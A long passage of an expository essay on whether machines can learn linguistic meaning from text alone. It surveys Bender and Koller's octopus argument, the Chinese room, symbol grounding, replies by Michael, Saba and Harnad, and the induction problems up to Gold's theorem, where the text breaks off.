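# Can Machines Learn the Meaning of Language from Data Alone, Without Cognition?

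## What it would mean to learn meaning from data without cognition

Whether a machine can learn the meaning of language from data alone is a question in linguistics, the philosophy of language and artificial intelligence. The data are usually text from enormous collections of books, articles and web pages, in which a program finds statistical patterns. The best-known programs that do this are language models, which assign probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word or piece of a word. They write fluent prose and answer questions on almost any subject. Researchers disagree about whether they have learned what words mean or only which words tend to occur near each other.

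Millière and Buckner (2026) open *The Philosophy of Language Models* with Descartes, who thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever someone said to it. Machines now do something close to that, and the doubts have shifted to what lies behind their answers. One challenge is that text contains the form of language but not its meaning. Another is that no theory of how anyone acquires a language can leave out the learner's cognition, meaning mental processes such as perceiving, remembering, inferring and working out what other people are trying to do. Because "meaning" and "cognition" each have several senses, someone can accept either challenge in one sense and reject it in another.

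### Form, and three things "meaning" can be

Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Bender and Koller (2020) use the word this way in *Climbing towards NLU*. A collection of text consists only of form. For example, the form of the sentence "The kettle is on" is a string of sixteen characters, including spaces. A program can store that string and record what came before and after it in a million documents without determining what the sentence means.

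Meaning might be reference, the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it is about. In "The kettle is on", "the kettle" picks out a particular kettle, and the sentence is true if that kettle is on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives the standard precise definition, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The reference of an expression is what it contributes to the truth or falsity of the sentences that contain it. A name contributes an object, and a predicate such as "is on" contributes a function that takes an object and returns "true" or "false".

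Meaning might also be inferential role, an expression's relations to other expressions or concepts. Anyone who accepts that the kettle is on may conclude that it is not off and, with a little everyday knowledge, that hot water is coming. The philosopher Robert Brandom bases his theory of meaning on such inferences. He starts with the difference between good and bad inferences and uses it to explain truth and reference, which reverses the usual order. On this view, nobody could grasp a single sentence by itself, since grasping it involves knowing its connections to many others.

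Two expressions can have the same reference but different inferential roles. Suppose, as W. V. Quine did, that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. Then "has a heart" and "has a kidney" have the same reference, but "every animal with a heart has a kidney" is informative, unlike "every animal with a heart has a heart". The corresponding abilities are also separable. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) borrow a distinction between inferential competence, used in tasks such as defining, paraphrasing and deducing, and referential competence, used in tasks such as recognising a chair or fetching a hammer on request. A system could define kettles and reason about them well but be unable to pick one out from a shelf.

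Communicative intention is what a speaker means to get across on a given occasion. A host who says "The kettle is on" to a guest reaching for her coat means that the guest should stay for tea. The same words are a warning when said to a child whose hand is near the spout. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) uses an example from Wittgenstein in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to mean that his coworkers should bring him one, though the word by itself stands only for a slab.

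The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that a speaker means something, in this sense, by an utterance when she intends her audience to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it because they recognise the intention. The definition has known counterexamples, such as reminding someone of something you know they already believe, and philosophers still dispute whether it can be repaired. But every version requires a speaker with intentions about somebody else's mind, so this is the sense of "meaning" from which cognition is hardest to remove. Even here, recovering what a human writer intended does not obviously require a machine to have intentions of its own.

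The three senses can be compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what an expression means from the question of which facts about people make it mean that. Grice's programme addresses the second question. One can hold that "kettle" refers to kettles because of what generations of speakers intended by it. Whether a machine without intentions can borrow that reference is a separate dispute. The choice of sense still matters a good deal to whether meaning can be learned from text alone. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and communicative intention, so a model could draw perfect inferences about kettles without meeting their standard.

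### How developers train a language model

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for instance, handles "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model itself is a very large mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The probabilities a model produces depend on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has between ten billion and a trillion of them. Developers initially set the weights at random, so the first predictions are no better than chance.

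The training procedure then takes a passage from the collection, say "The cat is on the mat", gives the model everything before the last word, and checks what probability it assigned to "mat". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The procedure uses calculus to work out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error and how steeply. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and moves on to another passage. Developers run this process, called gradient descent, for an enormous number of steps, without ever telling the program what a cat or a noun is.

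This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. They first train it on curated examples of prompts with good responses. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the first model's weights again. The rankings add information that was not in the text. Cheng and Cotterell describe this information as a signal about communicative success.

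A strictly text-only model is trained without images, sound, action or human ratings. The leading systems of 2026 are not text-only in this sense. The term "large language model" has also broadened. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it, where context allows, for models that also process images, code and commands to other software. Some systems look up information as they work. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to public genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Access to the databases presumably explains most of that gap.

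A current chatbot learns from pictures and ratings as well as text, so its performance does not directly test whether text alone can teach meaning. If it names the object in a photograph, it may have learned to do so from the pictures in its training. Its failures are slightly better evidence, since something it cannot learn from text, pictures and ratings together probably cannot be learned from the text alone. Cleaner tests use base models, or small models whose training text the experimenters control.

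### Three readings of "without cognition"

The phrase can describe the learner at the start, the procedure that changes it, or the system that comes out at the end.

*Blank start* is the claim that the learner begins with no concepts and no mental abilities. A language model with random weights fits this description about as well as anything could, but it still has an inductive bias. Any finite collection of text is compatible with many generalisations, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some of them over others. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which lets each token draw information from the others in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this helps a model connect "it" with "class". The design makes some patterns easier to learn than others even before training, so a learner that starts with no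 concepts is not necessarily blank in every respect.

*Mindless training* is the claim that the learning procedure is not a cognitive process. Gradient descent measures an error, adjusts some numbers and repeats. By contrast, a child might learn the word "kettle" by hearing her father say it, following his gaze and guessing which object he means. Her learning works through perception and guesses about what another person has in mind.

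*Mindless result* is the claim that the finished system has no cognitive processes, meaning that no process inside it counts as remembering, inferring or representing anything.

With gradient training, *mindless training* could be true and *mindless result* false. Suppose a passage describes someone who switches on a full kettle, talks on the telephone for ten minutes, and then returns, and the text continues "when she came back, the water was". A model that uses only the last few words will spread probability across the many words that could describe water. A model whose internal states track what has happened to the water will predict the next word better, both here and in similar passages. If gradient descent can reach weights that do this tracking, it will tend to move towards them because they lower the error. The training procedure itself includes no concept of water or of tracking.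 Yet the finished model would contain a process that follows a situation through time, which many people would call cognitive.

Natural selection is the familiar precedent for a process without thoughts producing something that thinks. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes evolution as the outermost of several nested loops of optimisation that produced the human brain. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give the comparison some formal backing. In a simple model of learning by reward, each successful response gains weight in proportion to its payoff. If the weights are read as shares of a population and the payoffs as fitness, the same model describes natural selection. The precedent shows only that such an outcome is possible. Evolution worked on animals that had to survive in a physical world,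 and a brain also learns a great deal from its own experience that no genome could hold, such as the words of its native language.

Whether any actual model has cognitive processes also depends on how we define cognitive processes such as reasoning. On one account that Millière and Buckner discuss in their 2026 survey, a person reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion, which seems to require beliefs and a point of view. More modest accounts require only general procedures that operate on the structure of internal states, whatever those states are about. Millière and Buckner find the case for reasoning in language models tenuous on the demanding account and increasingly suggestive on the modest ones. The same model could therefore count as evidence for meaning without cognition on one account but not on another. If it grasps what sentences mean through internal processes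 that qualify as inference, it has learned meaning through a mindless procedure, but its grasp of meaning still involves cognition.

### A system that learns and a theory that explains

People often confuse the question of whether a system can acquire meaning from data with the question of whether anyone can build a theory that explains how meaning is acquired. Bakers leavened bread for thousands of years before anybody knew what yeast was, and engineers might similarly build a machine that learns meaning without being able to explain how it does so.

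*Beyond Pattern Matching* applies to language models a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical system that carries them out. Developers know exactly what problem they set, because they chose it, and they can read every weight. But they can't learn from either what procedure the trained network follows, and a theory of acquisition would need at least that.

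A theory of how children learn language needs more than evidence that a model can learn it. In their 2024 paper, Millière and Buckner separate two claims about grammar made by linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky. The strong claim is that no amount of exposure to a language could be enough by itself to teach its grammar. The weaker claim is that the language children actually hear is not enough, so they must also have some innate knowledge. A language model that masters grammar seriously challenges the strong claim. It challenges the weaker one much less, because such models typically receive orders of magnitude more words than any child and learn without a body or a conversation partner.

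If a machine learned meaning from text, it would disprove the claim that this is impossible. It would not show that children learn that way, or provide a theory that leaves out cognition. Conversely, if every adequate theory of how humans learn meaning had to include the learner's mind, that would not settle what a differently built learner can do.

### The redescription fallacy

Training a language model to predict the next token does not show that it cannot reason, represent anything or understand a word. People often argue that because the model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and that it therefore has none of these abilities. If they were right, most of the distinctions above would be unnecessary. Millière and Buckner (2024) call this pattern of inference the redescription fallacy. They compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because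 it is only a set of hammers striking strings. The description of the piano is true, but to support the conclusion one would have to show that no arrangement of hammers and strings can produce harmony.

Their 2026 survey applies the diagnosis to token prediction and finds two mistakes in the argument. The argument leaves out later training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

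Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the point about later training with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children played with it, the manufacturer reworked it as a toy, with colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that anyone reformulated it for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues still count it as a water displacer. They class chatbots with Play-Doh because developers later optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. That seems right about chatbots, but it hardly supports the same conclusion about a text-only model, which has had no human ratings and perhaps no later training.

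The case for a text-only model has to rest on the difference between a model's training objective and a description of what it has learned. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but this does not explain why one of them can list the pitchers of the 1970s and yet cannot explain how to whisk an egg. Explaining that requires saying what each model has learned. They also ask why the sceptic stops at tokens, when one could describe the model at a lower level and say that it only multiplies numbers. Anybody who finds "predicts tokens" more informative than "multiplies numbers" has already accepted that a higher-level description can add something, and so needs a reason to reject descriptions at still higher levels.

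*Six misconceptions about large language models* grants that the popular argument is partly right, because current models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism. Exposing the fallacy in that argument removes a bad reason to deny that machines understand, but it doesn't show that they do. A model may pass a test because it memorised the answers or exploited a shallow regularity in the questions, and only experiments on trained models can show whether it did.

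The charge also does not apply to every argument that starts from how a model was trained. Millière and Buckner accept that the data and the objective limit what a system can learn, and that some of those limits may be provable in advance. Bender and Koller argue for such a limit in text-only models, illustrating the argument with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable. They claim that the training data lack something any learner of meaning would need, and the point that a piano is more than its hammers does not address that claim.

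## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender and Koller's argument, which they illustrate with an octopus, is about meaning as both communicative intention and reference. It builds on John Searle's argument about whether running a computer program could ever amount to understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's about how symbols come to stand for anything.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

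Searle, a philosopher, published his argument in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). By then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some researchers were claiming that computers already understood some ordinary language. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and doubts that he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then receives more Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the new symbols to the old ones by their shapes. He follows the rules and sends out strings of Chinese symbols. The people outside regard the symbols they send in as questions and his replies as excellent answers, yet he understands none of it. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

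The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies, of which two matter most here. The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the man, the rules and the paper together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, and so become the whole system, and still not understand. The robot reply is that the program would understand if it controlled a body with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the cameras' signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. If he is right about the robot, the problem with language models is not specific to text, and adding pictures or a body to their training would help no more than adding more text.

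Harnad, a cognitive scientist, asks in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who interpret them. He compares the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more characters. To learn what the words mean, she needs grounding, a connection between some of them and something outside language. A body might provide that connection.

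*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's target was narrower than Searle's. Harnad had in mind systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped to solve the problem by combining such systems with neural networks. Language models are themselves neural networks, so applying the dictionary problem to them requires a further argument. Gubelmann (2024) denies that the problem applies to them at all.

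The learner would not need to go outside the dictionary for every word. Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "big" as "not small", "small" as "not big" and "huge" as "very big". The first two definitions form a loop, so a learner who knows only "not" and "very" learns nothing from them. But if somebody teaches her "big" by showing her big things, she can work out the other two words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a whole dictionary as a network of words linked by their definitions, and examines how many words a learner must get from elsewhere before the definitions can supply the rest. In graph theory, this is the problem of finding the smallest set of points whose removal breaks every loop. For a real dictionary, that set may be as small as about a thousand words, from among those that children learn earliest (Harnad, 2025, *Category Learning, Turing Testing,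 LLMs & Symbol Grounding*).

### A relation with one side missing

The linguists Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intentions. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intention i. Understanding an utterance means working back from e to i.

Listeners do this using a second relation, C, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part of its meaning that stays the same on every occasion. A listener recovers the conventional meaning and combines it with what she knows about the situation and the speaker. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, "Never ask two China trips to the same party". The dictionary meaning of "China trip" is a journey, and the listener has to work out that the speaker means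 a person who has just returned from one. Conventional meanings also relate to things outside language, because it must be possible to check whether a sentence is true of some state of the world.

The argument then needs three assumptions:

1. Meaning relates expressions to things that are not language, such as intentions, ropes and bears.
2. A collection of text contains the expressions and none of the other things.
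3. A learner who sees only one side of a relation cannot work out how the two sides match.

If all three hold, a text-only model cannot learn meaning from any amount of text, since a larger collection still contains only expressions.

### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus, O, taps the cable on the sea floor. He is extremely intelligent and very good at finding statistical patterns, but he knows no English and can't see either island. After listening for a long time, he can predict B's replies very accurately. He then cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

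Bender and Koller concede that O might pass as B while the conversation stays on daily life, since small talk mostly serves a social purpose and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. He has noticed that they appear in the same contexts as "nail" and "mango", and that B used to answer messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that a person wrote the message and supplies a meaning for it herself.

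Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller think this question would expose O, because answering it requires connecting words to actual objects and reasoning about them.

Bender and Koller add a purer case, since the octopus has to give good advice as well as learn a language. Imagine a model that has read all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The meaning of a Java program is easy to define as the function that takes each input to the corresponding output. The model never sees a program run, but is then asked to execute one. In a companion case, a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and unfair, and they use that unfairness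 to show what the training data left out.

### Having no meaning and failing a test

The octopus story combines a claim about whether a text-only learner has meaning with a claim about how it will behave. Given Bender and Koller's definition and their assumptions about the data, the octopus lacks meaning even if he never makes a mistake. They also predict that he will make mistakes, and that a text-only system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Searle made no such prediction, and the man in his room always gives perfect answers.

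No performance could refute the claim about what O has. Bender and Koller come close to acknowledging this when they discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it would perhaps show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who shares their definition can say the same about every later success, while someone who thinks that meaning is inferential role can still credit O with knowing a good deal about what "coconut" means. That may be why better models have not ended the dispute. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described the field as deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

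The prediction of failure is weak, though it looks easier to test. As the computer scientist Julian Michael points out in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), it is only a claim that the learner would fail at least one test, so passing any particular test does not refute it. In an online discussion of the paper, Bender said that the story was meant to show what is missing from O's input, and that whether he could fool A was beside the point. Even so, the paper contains some specific forecasts.

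### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

In December 2019, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, OpenAI's language model. It continued A's plea about the bear and the sticks with "You're not going to get away with this!" In a more elaborate prompt, a character asks a survivalist for help. In five continuations, the advice included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, placing the sticks over one's head, and strapping them to one's chest. GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and on one attempt gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model.

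The forecast about arithmetic had failed by the summer of 2020. The blogger Gwern Branwen put several of the prompts to GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which the forecast covered because it was a text-only model. Michael reports that GPT-3 got the sums right. With some coaxing it also gave reasonable advice about the bear.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a set of teaching materials for undergraduates, also cites later work in which small transformers learned to add integers. He thinks Bender and Koller's forecast went wrong because they did not allow for a learner whose inductive bias leads it to build a model of whatever the data describe. Their reply to people who say that enough text would teach meaning has the same flaw. They argue that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But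 a short procedure can cover infinitely many cases without memorising them, as the procedure for addition does.

Michael was less impressed by the advice about the bear. He suspected that GPT-3 was roughly recalling published guidance on dealing with wildlife, whereas B was supposed to be solving a problem he had never met. But he did not accept GPT-2's failures as good evidence either, because a model may have learned something that its predictions of likely text do not reveal. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that contains "Three plus five equals" might be a story in which somebody gets it wrong. Michael gave a similar example from BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For "A robin is not a ____", its top suggestions were "robin" and "bird". This could mean that BERT ignores the word "not", or just that people seldom write what a robin isn't.

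Chatbots of 2025 and 2026 pass all the original tests easily. They add long numbers, criticise catapult designs and work out what a short Java program will print. Developers have trained them to answer questions, which removes Michael's worry about GPT-2, but the leading chatbots are not text-only. Even DeepSeek's R1, an early 2025 model that accepts only text, went through a training stage in which software checked its answers to mathematics and programming problems. Those checks provided information close to what Bender and Koller withheld from their Java learner. Their paper and the arguments about it have also been online since 2020, so the training data of current models probably includes the bear example.

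GPT-3's arithmetic results are therefore better evidence about text-only learners. They refute the forecast about arithmetic and make the general prediction of failure less plausible than it was in 2020. But arithmetic may have been a poor choice of example, because a program that receives only text can still count the items in it. This gives the program something to check "three" and "five" against, but not "coconut".

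### What programs and people write down

The Java case also has a gap, because programmers publish tests along with their code. A test might contain the line assertEquals(reverse("abc"), "cba"), which produces an error unless the function "reverse" turns "abc" into "cba". Nearly all published tests pass, so the line in effect gives an input and its correct output. Suppose a model has read the code for "reverse" and then the test up to the comma. To predict the rest reliably, it has to work out what the function does.

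Bender and Koller had heard this objection before they published. They grant that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Such a learner, they say, would already have partial grounding. Michael replies that nobody has to point the tests out, because the learner encounters them while predicting the next token, as it does everything else in the code. He adds that code also contains subtler clues. For example, programs look up items in a list by number, and the number nearly always falls within the length of the list, which limits what the arithmetic earlier in the program can have produced. Michael's argument seems more convincing, because any learner needs a general tendency to look for useful patterns, and it would be odd to count that as contact with the world.

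Ordinary text also contains assertions, explanations and reports of what resulted from people's actions. An exam paper may come with its answers, and a recipe describes how the dough will look if the cook adds too much water. The linguist Christopher Potts also raised the point about assertions in a 2020 essay. In a later interview, Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, he said he was seeing a lot of evidence that models learn to map words to human concepts, and that they are "on the road to true understanding". *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* analyzes the argument from assertions mathematically and finds that assertions are enough for some kinds of language but not others.

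The reply works less well for English than for Java. A program's inputs and outputs can be written as text, so a collection of tests contains examples of both sides of the relation that Bender and Koller call the meaning of Java. A recipe, by contrast, connects the word "dough" only to other words. English text can also be untrue, because people lie, joke and write novels, whereas programmers soon fix published tests that fail. Michael notes that a model of web text could be storing facts, common beliefs or what American schools teach. These overlap so much that the model does not have to separate them.

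### A toehold outside the text

More fundamentally, Michael objects to the assumption that nobody can learn about the unseen side of a relation. Statisticians do this routinely. Suppose a diary records only how many ice creams its owner ate each day. A program could discover from these numbers that there are two kinds of day, that each kind tends to come in runs, and that the owner eats more on one kind than on the other. It would not know that these were hot and cold days, but a single thermometer reading would be enough to label them all. This works only if the program assumes in advance that there are hidden states to find. Michael acknowledges the same limitation in hidden Markov models, the statistical tool for problems of this kind.

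Michael applies the idea to the octopus with colour words. In his example, O has learned from the cable where every colour word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but has no idea what these scales are. O then climbs ashore, and A shows him examples of light, dark, warm, cool and so on. He can now pick out something lavender, though nobody has ever shown him anything lavender while using the word. Michael says that O learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater, and partly on land".

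If that is right, text can supply a large part of what a learner needs to know what words refer to, but how much must come from elsewhere remains open. Bender said in the online discussion that a learner with a toehold could in principle combine it with the patterns in language and get a long way. This is a substantial but partial concession, since a text-only model never gets that toehold. Whether the model's knowledge of the scales counts as part of the meaning of "lavender" depends again on whether meaning is taken to be reference or inferential role.

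Guerzhoy asks his students to consider whether the octopus could begin to learn what the messages mean without leaving the sea. He compares O to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing what moved them. They could not experiment on the planets, and Kepler relied largely on Tycho Brahe's earlier observations. They had many theories to choose from, including some that fitted the data by adding circles upon circles. A preference for simpler theories helped them choose, and it might help O choose among the countless explanations that would fit the messages on the cable.

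Guerzhoy asks students how O might use the tides, or the difference between day and night, to identify words. He recognises that this is cheating, because O would be observing the world as well as the messages. He then asks about constants such as π. An octopus clever enough to have worked out some geometry would recognise 3.14159 wherever it appeared, and could start decoding from there. The comparison with astronomy is less convincing because the starting points differ. Astronomers saw the planets and knew that their records described something in the sky, while O has to discover that the signals are about anything at all. Guerzhoy concludes only that we have no clear reason to think the task impossible.

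### The knowledge that speakers leave out

Walid Saba, who builds language software, makes a separate argument that does not depend on how anyone defines meaning. In *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, which The Gradient published in 2021, he starts from the fact that speakers leave out whatever they expect their listeners to know already. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", "it" refers to the suitcase. If the last word were "big", "it" would refer to the trophy. Speakers don't explain this because everyone knows that a thing has to be smaller than its container. Saba calls this the missing text phenomenon. He argues that understanding consists in recovering the missing information, and that a program cannot learn this information from text because the text does not contain it.

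Saba offers what he calls a formal proof. He argues that learning from data is a form of compression, because it replaces many examples with one general rule, whereas understanding requires expanding a compressed message, so the two are contradictory. But compression and expansion normally go together. If a sender and a receiver have the same predictive model, the sender can leave out whatever the model would predict, and the receiver can use the model to restore it. Saba's own account of conversation has this structure, with common knowledge in place of the model. A program that has learned to predict text well could therefore plausibly do the expansion he says it cannot.

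His statistical argument is that "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts with equal probability, so no statistics could distinguish the two versions of the trophy sentence. He estimates that a program would need to see around 40 million variations to learn to handle such sentences. But according to Quanta Magazine, GPT-3 had correctly answered nearly 90 per cent of one set of these sentences, known as Winograd schemas, in 2020. By 2021, models with extra training on the task had reached about 97 per cent on another set, roughly the human level. Michael cites research showing that the schemas contained accidental clues, so the scores probably overstate what the models knew. They are still hard to reconcile with the claim that the two versions are statistically identical. "Small" and "big" may be equally common after "too" in general, but not given the rest of the story.

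Saba also underestimates how much of the common knowledge that speakers leave out of a particular sentence is written down somewhere in millions of books. Dictionaries describe suitcases as containers, and picture books for toddlers are full of things going inside other things. A novel in which somebody sits on a suitcase to close it is evidence that suitcases have limited room.

However, what people write is a distorted sample of what they know. Michael points out that people mention black sheep because they are unusual, and that "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". Some knowledge, such as how hard to squeeze an avocado to tell whether it is ripe, is rarely put into words. Saba's argument therefore supports the more limited conclusion that a text-only learner will have gaps in its knowledge and a skewed sense of what is normal.

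His last argument is that neural networks cannot distinguish expressions with the same reference, such as "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great", because the networks work with numbers. For language models, the opposite difficulty seems more likely. A text-only model has no access to Aristotle himself, only to the two expressions and the different contexts in which people use them, so telling them apart should be easier than equating them.

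### Harnad on language models

Harnad has not changed his mind about grounding, but he concedes much more about what models can do than Bender and Koller did in 2020. He distinguishes two versions of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. To pass T2, a machine's use of words must be indistinguishable from a person's. To pass T3, it must also be indistinguishable from a person in what it can do with the things its words refer to, which requires a robot. In December 2025, Harnad wrote that language models pass T2 by cheating. They draw on an enormous store of text by people whose words are grounded, and he thinks Turing never considered that a machine might have access to nearly everything humans had written. So he expects no telltale failure in conversation. In *Language writ large* (2025), he says that ChatGPT does not understand and that nobody knows how it does so well without understanding.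 He suspects that part of the explanation is regularities of language that matter only at very large scale.

Harnad also disagrees with Searle about robots. Searle could carry out a T2 program himself by following its rules, and he would know from his own experience that he understood nothing. He could not become a T3 robot by following rules, because sensing and moving are more than computation. The Chinese room therefore gives no reason to deny that the robot understands. Harnad leaves open whether a robot that passed T3 would feel anything, and whether understanding requires feeling.

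One of Harnad's test cases is a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, published in *Doing and Feeling*. He showed it a diagram of two triangles and asked for an angle. It answered 50 degrees, later 25, and reached the correct 155 only after he described the figure at length. He takes this as a sign that its words have no connection to shapes. A single conversation is weak evidence, though. Claude had missed the marks showing that two sides were equal, but it also kept choosing the wrong angle after he described the layout in words.

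Harnad says that learners ground words in two stages. In direct grounding, a learner finds out by trial and error which things belong to a category, such as which mushrooms are safe to eat. In indirect grounding, she learns a new category from a description in words she has already grounded. Harnad says a language model can do neither, but it can give definitions to a learner who can do both. Like a dictionary, it does not have to understand the definitions it provides, so a child or a robot that had grounded its first thousand words could learn the rest from a chatbot.

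Those thousand words look like the toehold that Michael was asking about. Harnad insists that grounding has to come first and that other words build on it, while Michael's octopus reads for years and grounds his words at the end. The argument about dictionaries does not seem to favour Harnad's order. An octopus who memorised every definition and then came ashore to learn a thousand words would have the same definitions and grounded words as a child who learned the thousand words first. If the octopus could then put them together, a text-only model might be missing only a small part of what it needs, even if, as Harnad believes, none of its words refers to anything until it has that part.

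## The argument that no theory of acquisition can leave out cognition

Bender and Koller gave their octopus great intelligence and asked what his data lacked. Other arguments focus on the learner and hold that no data can teach a language unless the learner also contributes something. The claim that no theory of language acquisition can leave out the learner's cognition combines several of these arguments. Different people made them for different purposes and disagree about how much the learner must contribute. Some arguments require only that the learner prefer some patterns to others, while the philosopher Jerry Fodor's requires a stock of concepts. Most of the arguments are about grammar, and where they are about meaning, they mainly concern reference.

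### When too many rules fit the data

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about an invented word, "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first dug up in 2051 will be blue. Nobody expects this, but the observations alone do not rule it out.

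W. V. Quine gave a similar example about words in 1960. A linguist is visiting people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "gavagai". She writes down "rabbit", but the word could also apply to the attached parts of a rabbit, or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not show which is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at its parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these the speakers mean. Even if he was wrong, a theory of acquisition has to explain why children take such a word to mean rabbits rather than their parts or stages.

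Grammar has the same problem. In *Formal models of language learning*, Pinker (1979) considers a learner who has heard only "the dog barks". The language could consist of every string of three words, every sequence of an article, a noun and a verb, all the sentences of English, or that one sentence plus everything in the *New York Times* of July 4, 1976. Hearing more sentences rules out some possible languages, but infinitely many always remain.

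The reasoning behind all these examples is:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many generalisations, which disagree about new cases.
2. The examples give no reason to prefer one of these generalisations, because all of them fit.
3. A learner that goes beyond its examples does prefer one.
4. So the preference comes from the learner.

A learner cannot generalise without an inductive bias, which is a preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the same data. Suppose a learner knows which strings belong to a small language, except for twenty it has no information about. About a million languages (two to the power of twenty) fit what it knows, and exactly half of them include any given unknown string. Unless the learner favours some of these languages over others, it can only guess at random whether an unknown string belongs.

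Neural networks have such biases even when nobody designed them in. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, cite an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fitted both a rule based on hierarchical structure and a rule based on linear order. Transformers apparently inferred the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, inferred the linear one. The examples were the same, so the difference came from the networks.

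The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the learner's contribution is cognitive. A program that fits a straight line to points on a graph has a strong inductive bias, and nobody would say it thinks. The argument's conclusion is also uncontroversial. The philosopher Gabe Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, calls the blank slate incoherent and says both sides of the debate about language have given it up. The two sides disagree about whether humans have inborn learning systems that serve only language, or learn language with general abilities such as recognising patterns and working out what other people have in mind.

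### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold stated the problem mathematically. In his setting, a language is a set of strings, and the learner knows only that its target belongs to a certain class of languages. Sentences arrive one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses a grammar. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct grammar and never changes its guess again, even if it cannot tell that it has done so.

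Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. A small example shows why. Let Language 0 contain only the phrase "old". Language 1 also contains "very old", Language 2 adds "very very old", and so on. One more language, which resembles English, allows any number of "very"s. Suppose that some learner could identify every language on this list. A malicious teacher could then proceed as follows:

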